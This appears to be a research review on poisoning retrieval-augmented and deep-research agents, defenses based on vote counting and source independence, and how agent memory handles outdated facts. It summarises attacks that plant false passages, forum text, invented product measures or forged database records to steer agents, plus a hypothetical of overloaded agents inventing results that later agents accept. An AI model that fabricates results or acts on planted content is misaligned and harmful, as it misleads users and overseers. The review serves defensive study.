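Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes one that plants a single text per question. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters when one of ten retrieved passages came from an attacker. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's answer 24% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the type of attack. Evidently, a model that reads ten passages together doesn't just follow the majority.

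### Agents that do their own research

A deep research agent plans a series of searches, reads up to hundreds of web pages and writes a report with citations. Anyone who can edit a page it reads may be able to influence the report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested this by adding about 13 words to search results from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit. Altering one page put the false content in 30.7% of the reports by Co-STORM, an open-source research system. Co-STORM found the page in only 60.6% of runs, so about half the runs that found it repeated its claim.

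An attacker can also change what the agent looks for. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, planted pages that contained no instructions but introduced an invented measure for comparing products. Across 3,520 runs in a closed test environment, this made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. The same number of pages containing ordinary prompt injections, or written to appeal to AI search engines, had almost no effect. Software for detecting planted instructions failed to stop the invented measure, presumably because the pages contained none.

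An attacker can exploit the way a research agent chooses its next search from what it has already read. *FORGE* (2026) describes how one false document, read early, can redirect the agent's plan and lead it to more of the attacker's documents. If the agent searches for a measure that only the attacker uses, it will mostly find the attacker's pages, and it may then report their agreement as if they were independent sources.

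Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that had followed planted pages all the way through a commercial research product. It is therefore unclear whether commercial products filter their sources better than the open systems researchers usually test.

### Newer models and trusted databases

Better models reject some false claims that older ones accepted. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested agents that solve computer security exercises using a library of write-ups. A single false write-up could change what an agent did, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some that Opus 4 had adopted. When an attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it by reasoning. An attack's success depended partly on whether the agent had access to evidence that could disprove the claim. A security agent can often check a write-up by running a command, but a research agent usually has only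 more pages to read.

Models accept information from a company's own database much more readily. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) altered a database that records which parts of a large program call which others. They added records of a nonexistent function that supposedly cleaned users' input before it reached another database, to prevent SQL injection. Before the change, an agent reported that it could not confirm any protection. Afterwards, it traced the false records and concluded that the risk seemed to be under control.

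The researchers then ran a test of this kind 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the question pointed directly at the false record, the agents accepted it in all 269 valid trials. When the question was open-ended, they accepted it in 3% to 55% of trials, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 never accepted the record when it was pasted into the prompt but always accepted it when it came from a tool, so testing with pasted data can make an agent look safer than it is.

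Warnings in the standing instructions had no effect. A "devil's advocate" check was useless because it flagged sound data as often as false data. Letting the agent compare the database with other tools worked better, reducing unquestioning acceptance to between 0% and 25%. This is good evidence for corroboration, since the attacker had altered the database but not the other tools. But corroboration helps most when the second source explicitly contradicts the first. In one run, an agent searched the company's work records for any sign of the new function and found none, but it kept its conclusion because it reasoned that not every change appears in those records.

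Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also point to read-only access as a simpler remedy. Their attack required permission to write to the database, which many agents' tools share with every user, so read-only access would have blocked it.

### Errors that nobody planted for the agent

False content can mislead an AI search service without a sophisticated attack. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions the best-known case, in which Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web pages. Most readers would recognise that as nonsense, but fewer would notice a wrong tax deadline.

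Errors also arise inside the retrieval software, which cuts long documents into chunks before a search. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that this step alone can lose the answer. If a contract says that a discount applies "except to orders under €500" and the exception falls into the next chunk, the agent has a genuine quotation from a correct document but draws a false conclusion from it. The paper also reports that in some cases, finding more of the relevant passages made the final answers worse.

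Citations give limited protection against such errors. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that the cited sources fully supported only about half the sentences in AI search engines' answers. Today's systems may do better, but a reader still has to open a source to check whether it supports the answer.

Agents can't avoid these problems by ignoring what they retrieve. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a small Llama model answered 2% of questions about recent news correctly from memory and 61% with retrieved passages.

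### Counting separate answers

Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence, RobustRAG, that prevents one passage from affecting how the model reads another. For each passage, the model either answers the question using only that passage or abstains. The software then counts the answers. A false passage can therefore change only one answer, however persuasive it is.

For multiple-choice questions, this makes it possible to prove that an attack cannot change the result. Suppose the leading answer has A votes and the runner-up has B, and an attacker replaces k of the passages. At worst, all k had voted for the leader and now vote for the runner-up. The leader then has A − k votes and the runner-up has B + k. The leader still wins if

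A − k > B + k, or equivalently A − B > 2k.

The lead must therefore exceed 2k, because each replaced passage can move a vote from one side to the other, which cuts the lead by two. The attacker can't do better by promoting any other answer, since every other answer starts with B votes or fewer.

If seven of ten passages give one answer, two give another and one gives none, the first answer leads by 5. Each passage an attacker replaces can cut that lead by at most 2. If he replaces two, the first answer still wins, 5 to 4 at worst. If he replaces three, the second answer can win 5 to 4.

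Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds passages, which pushes the lowest-ranked ones off the list. They count only the votes of the passages that must remain and require a lead of more than k. In the example, if the two passages that drop out had both supported the leader, the count would be 5 to 2, and the lead of 3 would be enough against two false passages. Their version can also guarantee more, because the lowest-ranked passages may not have supported the leader.

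Free-text answers are harder to count because answers such as "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing but are worded differently. RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops the rare keywords. The model then answers again using only the remaining keywords.

With one false passage among ten, the software could guarantee a correct result for 69% of multiple-choice news questions on a small Llama model, but for only 34% of news questions that required short written answers. The 34% guarantee covers every possible attack. Under the attacks that the researchers tried, the software answered 64% of these short-answer questions correctly, compared with at most 9% for plain retrieval.

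The guarantee protects the leading answer whether or not it is true, so if most of the original passages were wrong, it would protect a wrong answer. It also holds only if the number of false passages stays within a limit, which the voting does not enforce. It would have given no protection against the original attack by Zou and colleagues, which supplied nearly all the passages.

### The accuracy that voting costs

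Xiang and colleagues reported that RobustRAG lost little accuracy on most questions when there was no attack, but Quan and colleagues found larger losses on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require combining facts from two documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points, for example from 73% to 57% with one model. A model that sees one passage at a time can't combine facts from different passages. If one page says who founded a company and another says where that person was born, the model can't work out the founder's birthplace from either page alone.

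Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to keep more of the information. Their system also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers. It selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of those the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads the selected documents together.

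The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. The first number in each cell is the score without an attack, and the second is the score after an attacker planted an instruction in the top-ranked document. Planting false statements instead produced a similar pattern.

| Method | News questions | Search questions | Short biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 77 / 49 | 66.6 / 31.2 | 81 / 65.6 |
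| RobustRAG | 71 / 68 | 60.4 / 57.6 | 61.2 / 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 | 66 / 59.6 | 80.1 / 77.9 |

RobustRAG lost about 20 points on biographies, where keywords are a poor substitute for full text, and ReliabilityRAG lost about one. However, Shen and colleagues assume that highly ranked pages are harder to corrupt. Someone can add false information to a popular forum page by posting a comment, and the comment then benefits from the page's high rank.

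RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, uses a separate model to measure how each document changes that model's internal numbers, and removes the documents that differ most from the majority. When one of ten documents came from an attacker, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time. When five of the ten were false, accuracy on one set of questions fell to 31%. Like the other two systems, RAGSentinel needs accurate documents to outnumber false ones.

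### Five sources, or one source five times

A majority is good evidence only if its members could have been wrong separately. Suppose that an agent consults five sources, each of which has a 20% chance of giving the same wrong answer and otherwise gives the right one. If they are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or all five are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058, or about 5.8%.

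If all five sources copy one original, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong just as often if only three of the five share an original, because those three always form a majority and the other two can never change the result.

| Five sources, each wrong 20% of the time | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of error when all five agree |
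|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Three copies of one original, two independent | 20% | 1.5% |
| Five copies of one original | 20% | 20% |

The last column matters most to an agent, because the agent sees only that its sources agree. When they all agree, the chance that they are wrong can be one in a thousand or one in five. Recognising copies helps, because an agent that counted the three copies as a single source would have three independent votes and a wrong majority 10.4% of the time.

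The calculation assumes that wrong sources all make the same mistake. Honest, independent mistakes usually differ. For example, two clerks who mistype an account number rarely enter the same wrong number. When several sources share an unusual error, they probably copied it or come from the same attacker.

Web pages often copy each other, so a manufacturer's mistaken specification may appear in fifty online shops, and a news agency's error in a hundred newspapers. Software can group pages with nearly identical text, but it will miss rewritten copies. Zou and colleagues used a language model to write their false texts, and it easily produced several versions of the same claim.

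Attackers use fake accounts and websites to make sources look independent. Luo and colleagues tried recording where each piece of material came from, which kept the agents' reports useful and offered some protection, but an attacker could get around it by placing the bait on several sites. Luo and colleagues also cite HAE-GEO, an experiment by Bi and colleagues, in which false pages that supported one another made agents less likely to recognise suspicious evidence. A few extra pages repeating a false claim can make it more convincing to an agent that trusts agreement.

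Agents built on the same model are not independent either. They have learned the same false facts and may misread a passage in the same way. This also limits RobustRAG, because all ten votes come from one model. Using different models would reduce some of these errors but would not protect against false data that they all read. In the test by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, nine models from three companies reached the same wrong conclusion because they had consulted the same database.

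### Errors that pass from agent to agent

When agents work together, one agent's conclusion becomes another's source. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical breakdown in which overloaded agents start inventing results and later agents accept them as true. By then, the original evidence may no longer be in any agent's context.

The tests on Co-STORM show how easily this can happen. The system prepares a report through a conversation among several language-model agents that share a store of notes. Whenever a search returned the altered text, it entered the store without any agent filtering it out, although about half the final reports in those runs did not mention it. In TrustFork, orchestrators often acted on risky advice despite contrary evidence, which suggests that a later agent can't be relied on to correct an earlier one.

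Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same false claims. Suppose each of three agents misses a false claim half the time. If their mistakes are independent, the claim gets past all three 12.5% of the time. If they all miss the same claims, it gets past them 50% of the time, and the second and third reviews add nothing. The two agents that took each other's agreement as proof of their owner's identity on Discord wrongly treated their judgments as independent.

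A reviewing agent should therefore go back to the original document or, better, to a source the first agent did not use. Agents could also pass on the origin of each claim with the claim. If three subagents report the same price and all name the same web page, the orchestrator can see that it has one source. The records of origin must be accurate, so ordinary software should attach them, as it does with integrity labels.

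### When only one source knows

Many independent sources can confirm some facts, such as the height of a mountain or the result of an election, but other facts come from a single source. For example, a supplier decides which bank account it wants its customers to use, and everyone else can only repeat what the supplier has told them.

Suppose the accounts agent finds account 2086 in the company's record and account 7702 in an email, on an invoice and on what appears to be the supplier's website. The vote is 3 to 1 for 7702. If a fraudster wrote the email, forged the invoice and built an imitation website, those three votes come from one person. If the supplier had really moved to a new account, its own email, invoice and website would give the same 3 to 1 result. The guarantee doesn't help either, because the lead of 2 is not more than 2k even when k is 1.

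A bank can provide some independent evidence because it keeps its own record of who holds an account, which could show that account 7702 belongs to a stranger. But if the supplier has two accounts, the bank can't tell which one it wants customers to use. Only the supplier knows that, so calling the supplier on the number on file provides better evidence than ten more matching documents would.

Voting is also biased against recent changes. On the day the supplier moves to account 4417, every old invoice and every customer's records still show 2086. Even if all these sources are genuine, an agent that counted them would confidently pay the wrong account.

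## Can an agent tell when its information is out of date?

An outdated record may never be corrected. In early 2026, such a record contributed to an outage at Amazon. According to Amazon, an AI tool inferred inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed it, and the company's systems let the mistake have a wider effect than it should have. The outage was one of several to hit Amazon's shopping website and app within a week.

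*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report of a larger problem, with four severe incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The newspaper had also seen an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents over several months. Someone deleted that line before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It did not say whether the incident with the wiki was the six-hour one. Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of AI, and outsiders can't examine the document, so the wider dispute remains open.

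In Amazon's account, the agent only gave advice, and the website broke after a person acted on it. If an agent made such changes itself, no engineer would have a chance to notice that the page was out of date, so the agent would have to.

### Changes that nobody announces

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect when something a user says makes an earlier remark obsolete. The user does not point out the change in any of the 400 test scenarios.

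In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, which Chao and colleagues call a co-referential conflict. For example, a user says that he lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different one, which they call a propagated conflict. For example, a user who enjoys cycling to work every day later says that he broke his leg playing basketball, which implies that he can't cycle to work for now.

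The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in total. The first is a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second is worded as if the old fact were still true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle because the user rides it every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as how to get to work this week. A good answer to it takes the broken leg into account without a reminder.

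The researchers used language models to write the scenarios, then checked and edited them. They placed each pair of remarks among 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens in all, and removed conversations that might give other hints about the change. A Google model graded the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of its mistakes came from grading too strictly.

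The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first number in each pair is for co-referential conflicts and the second for propagated ones.

| System | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
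| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem (with GPT-4o-mini) | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM (with GPT-4o-mini) | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models without a memory system. It usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the user had moved, but when a question assumed that he hadn't, it mostly answered as if that were true. Real users often make requests with outdated assumptions because they forget what they have told the agent or don't see that it matters.

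Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all with GPT-4o-mini. Only LightMem clearly beat GPT-4o-mini alone, and the other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the memory systems, which had to find the two relevant conversations themselves. The full history was too long for GPT-4o-mini alone, so the researchers removed some irrelevant conversations but always kept those two.

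LightMem's main problem was that it rarely marked old notes for an update when it stored new information. It found the matching old note among the three closest in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old notes for an update. Retrieving the new information later was a smaller problem. For questions that took the old fact for granted, the new remark was among the retrieved notes 77.5% of the time, but even then 99% of the answers were wrong. In one scenario, LightMem correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, then recommended neighbourhood resources in Seattle when a question assumed that he still lived there.

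### Deciding when the news arrives

CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers, checks for outdated facts when a remark comes in. A model extracts facts about the user's current situation and files them under fixed headings, such as health or transport. It then searches for old facts that the change might affect, including those under other headings, so a broken leg filed under health prompts a search of transport. The model decides whether to keep, retire or replace each old fact, or to mark the current situation as unknown. CUPMEM answers questions using only facts that are still active.

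The "unknown" marker is for cases where new information shows that a stored fact is out of date but doesn't supply a replacement. If the user breaks his leg, for example, the agent can infer that he has stopped cycling to work, but not whether he now takes the bus or stays at home.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMEM did worst on ordinary requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro alone did better. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Its fixed headings also limit the kinds of facts it can track.

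Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so the score also misses an important kind of error, discarding an old fact that still holds. A system passes the direct questions if it recognises that the old fact may no longer be valid. An agent that doubted everything it remembered would therefore do well on those questions, although it would soon frustrate its user.

Newer models have been tried on versions of this test, but under different conditions. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 got 39.5% right from short excerpts of the conversations. It had less information than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the excerpts contained both of the relevant remarks in only 58% of scenarios. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the propagated conflicts into a task for a team of agents. Without any special treatment of old memories, Gemini 3 Flash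 scored 70% and a July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 22%. Results evidently depend heavily on the model, and the strongest current models might well beat 55.2% on the original test.

### An old fact beside its replacement

Models can go wrong even when a change is stated outright. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (October 2026) gave two Qwen models numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same matter. If an early statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one named Thomas Kyd, the right answer under the test's rules was Kyd.

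For each of 74 questions, the researchers tested two models with two sets of four statements. The first set held the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3, with 14 billion, both answered every question correctly with the first set. With the second, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3's to 87.8%. All 50 wrong answers were the obsolete answer.

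When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the number of retrieved statements from about 4 to 34, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was retrieved every time. With a longer history, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

These were small models, and the obsolete answers were often true in the real world. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France may resist a note that says it is Harare. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this resistance from a general tendency to favor old facts. No model has learned the packaging supplier's account number in training, so an accounts agent might accept the newer number more readily.

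A program can keep a model from relying on outdated statements by showing it only the latest one. *StateFuse* (2026) reports that a memory that kept only the latest value correctly answered 97.5% of 282 questions from the same public benchmark, MemoryAgentBench. Three designs that kept the older values did equally well. In a second test, agents could verify a disputed fact before they acted. Designs that preserved the conflicting values always led to the right action. The memory that kept only the latest value hid the conflict, so agents couldn't check it, and it led to confident mistakes in 40% of cases.

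Results on announced changes are also weak evidence of how agents handle unannounced ones. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) examines how many of MemoryAgentBench's conflict questions a program can answer simply by trusting the last statement. If such a program can pass, a high score is not evidence of judgement. The paper contrasts MemoryAgentBench with StateMemBench, which is designed to mislead systems that always trust the most recent statement.

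### How long ago was that?

An agent's information may also have gone out of date without anyone contradicting it. A person who looked up a share price in the morning will check it again in the afternoon, but won't recheck the radius of the Earth. But an agent normally can't tell whether a minute or a week has passed before the user's next message, unless its software adds the time.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether timestamps help. They prepared 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already used a tool to look something up and the user then asked a question that depended on the result. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should use the tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept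 the 3,016 cases in which the right choice was fairly clear.

Each of 18 models received a score that averaged two rates: how often it used the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that always or never used the tool would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. The timestamps mostly made models use tools more often, whether or not people wanted them to, and telling the models directly how much time had passed helped little.

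Models also used the tool more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they were roughly estimating how much time had passed from the number of messages. Cheng and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' written reasoning and found that it mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, even though the models had been given the time.

A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on people's preferences greatly improved small open models. All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *ChronoState* (2026) instead feeds the elapsed time to the model as a separate number outside the visible text, but tests this in a simplified setting without a working agent.

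For many tools, software can track the age of information so that the model doesn't have to. It can give each result a lifetime, as websites do with saved pages, and repeat an expired lookup before the model answers. Somebody has to choose those lifetimes, but it is easier to decide once that share prices expire after a minute than to rely on a model to remember this in every conversation. Lifetimes are less useful for facts that change unpredictably, such as whether someone commutes by bicycle.

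### Where a rule falls short

Yadav's memory system, MemStrata, retires a fact when a new one arrives with the same subject and relation. This works for a new account number. But if a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg, the two facts have different relations, so MemStrata would keep both as current. A developer could add a rule that injuries affect transport, and another that a night shift affects evening plans, but nobody could list every such connection. To infer that one fact makes another out of date, a system has to understand what both mean, and an agent usually needs a language model for that.

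Xiong and colleagues compared the two approaches. In their tests, one agent leaves a team of five, the other four change the shared plans, and the agent returns with its old memories. Their system, TRACE, first removes memories that have expired or that an explicit record has replaced. A model then looks for later events that might undermine the remaining memories, and checks each suspected case separately. Finally, fixed rules check, among other things, whether the agent is allowed to see each memory and whether the memory has a recorded source.

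When updates stated what they replaced, TRACE had no consistent advantage. With a Qwen model, for example, it scored 65.2% and MemStrata scored 66.1%. The results were different on 60 scenarios with propagated conflicts from STALE.

| System (all with a Qwen model) | Correct answers | Tokens per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment of old memories | 33.3% | about 217,000 |
| MemStrata | 31.1% | about 217,000 |
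| TRACE | 58.9% | about 500,000 |
| CUPMEM | 80.6% | about 1,995,000 |

MemStrata did no better than no special treatment, as expected when no new fact matches an old one. Judgement helped, but CUPMEM used about nine times as many tokens as MemStrata. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt MemStrata themselves, and some of them work for the company MemTensor, so an independent comparison would be useful.

In another of their tests, the returning agent's memory was out of date in half the cases, and in the other half it was still valid and the team's newer version was wrong. MemStrata always accepts the newer statement, so it handled the first half correctly and failed on the second. TRACE kept 96% of the valid information and rejected 99% of the invalid information. However, an agent that forgot everything on its return answered slightly more questions correctly than one with TRACE (96.4% compared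 with 94.3%), so the answers can't have depended much on the memories TRACE had sorted.

An agent that uses judgement to detect outdated information can also reject facts that still hold. Sun and He found that when they used GPT-4o-mini to check replies for outdated assumptions, accuracy on ordinary questions about past conversations fell from 60% to 43%. A stronger model avoided that loss but still flagged more than a third of those questions as resting on something outdated. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had labelled the conversations for changes.

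### A model proposes and a program checks

Several systems now use a model to flag facts that may have expired and ordinary software to determine whether each flag takes effect. Sun and He's StateAuditor does this after the agent has drafted a reply.

One way to catch outdated assumptions is to have a model look for them in the draft itself. GPT-5.5 found them in 88% of cases when the question was direct and in all cases when the question took the old fact for granted, but in only 38% of cases for ordinary requests. For example, a list of weekend ideas may suit only someone in Seattle without naming the city, so the draft contains no false statement to catch. StateAuditor therefore also starts from what has changed in the user's life and checks whether the draft fits.

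To propose a change, the model must quote the old fact and the new one from its memory. A program then checks that each quotation closely matches a single stored entry and that the new entry is later than the old one. If the proposal passes, a model rewrites the reply. This method raised the share of correct answers on STALE from 39.5% to 73.6%. An earlier version, without the quoted and checked proposals, reached 68.6%.

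The program contributed almost nothing to that improvement. Accuracy on 100 scenarios fell from 73.3% to 67.7% when the researchers removed both the proposals and their checks, but was 74.0% when they removed only the checks. The program rejected all 900 proposals that were deliberately given a false quotation, the wrong order of dates or an incomplete explanation. However, it also accepted all 290 proposals in which the quotations were genuine and in the right order but the new fact did not replace the old one. Sun and He acknowledge that their program verifies only where a statement came from and when, and leaves the model to interpret it.

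The system rarely discarded good information. It wrongly corrected a fact as outdated in 7 of 237 cases without a real change, and it caught 87.5% of real changes. But it often asked users to confirm things that had not changed, and it rewrote about 80% of the replies that needed no correction. A version that made corrections but asked no questions rewrote only 3% of those replies and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Neither the original system nor a version with an added check of meaning significantly improved accuracy on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

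A proposal should have less authority when a mistake would do more harm. If an agent wrongly concludes that its user has stopped cycling, it can suggest the bus, give its reason, and let the user correct it. The accounts agent needs a stricter arrangement. Suppose the packaging supplier writes that it has merged with a competitor. The email contains no account number, so it doesn't trigger a supersession rule. A model might reasonably suspect that the supplier's bank account will change too, but it should not retire account 2086, because the merged company may keep it.

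The model could instead propose that someone confirm the account before the next payment. The software would record the proposal with its date and the email that prompted it, and hold the payment until a clerk had telephoned to check. A needless proposal would lead to one unnecessary telephone call. If an email gave account 7702, the model could propose the same check but could not enter the new number. StateAuditor's check of quotations and dates would not protect against this fraud, because a fraudster's email is a real entry with a later date than the supplier's record. CUPMEM's "unknown" marker comes closer, because it lets a model stop relying on an old value without choosing a new one.

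This arrangement could still fail if the model raised doubts so often that clerks began releasing payments without calling.

### A fair comparison

A test could decide between rules, judgement and a combination of the two by running all three on the same model, with the same dated notes and token budget. It should also run the model with only the dated notes, which Yadav's test of MemStrata did not do.

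The test cases should include announced changes, propagated changes, and news that seems to affect an old fact but doesn't, such as a broken finger that leaves the user able to cycle. Some of the newer statements should be false, and some changes should be temporary, such as a broken leg that later heals. Chao and colleagues timed their questions so that the new situation still applied, so STALE can't show whether an agent would suggest cycling again once the leg had healed.

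The researchers should count three errors separately: using an outdated fact, discarding a good one, and asking an unnecessary question. A single accuracy score may not show that a system avoids one error by committing another. If the model with dated notes matched the rule on announced changes, operators would have less reason to let a program retire facts, though they might still want it to keep a history. If judgement caught the propagated changes but dropped many good facts, combining it with the rule would be worth the extra resources only if the combination kept those facts without asking people too many questions.
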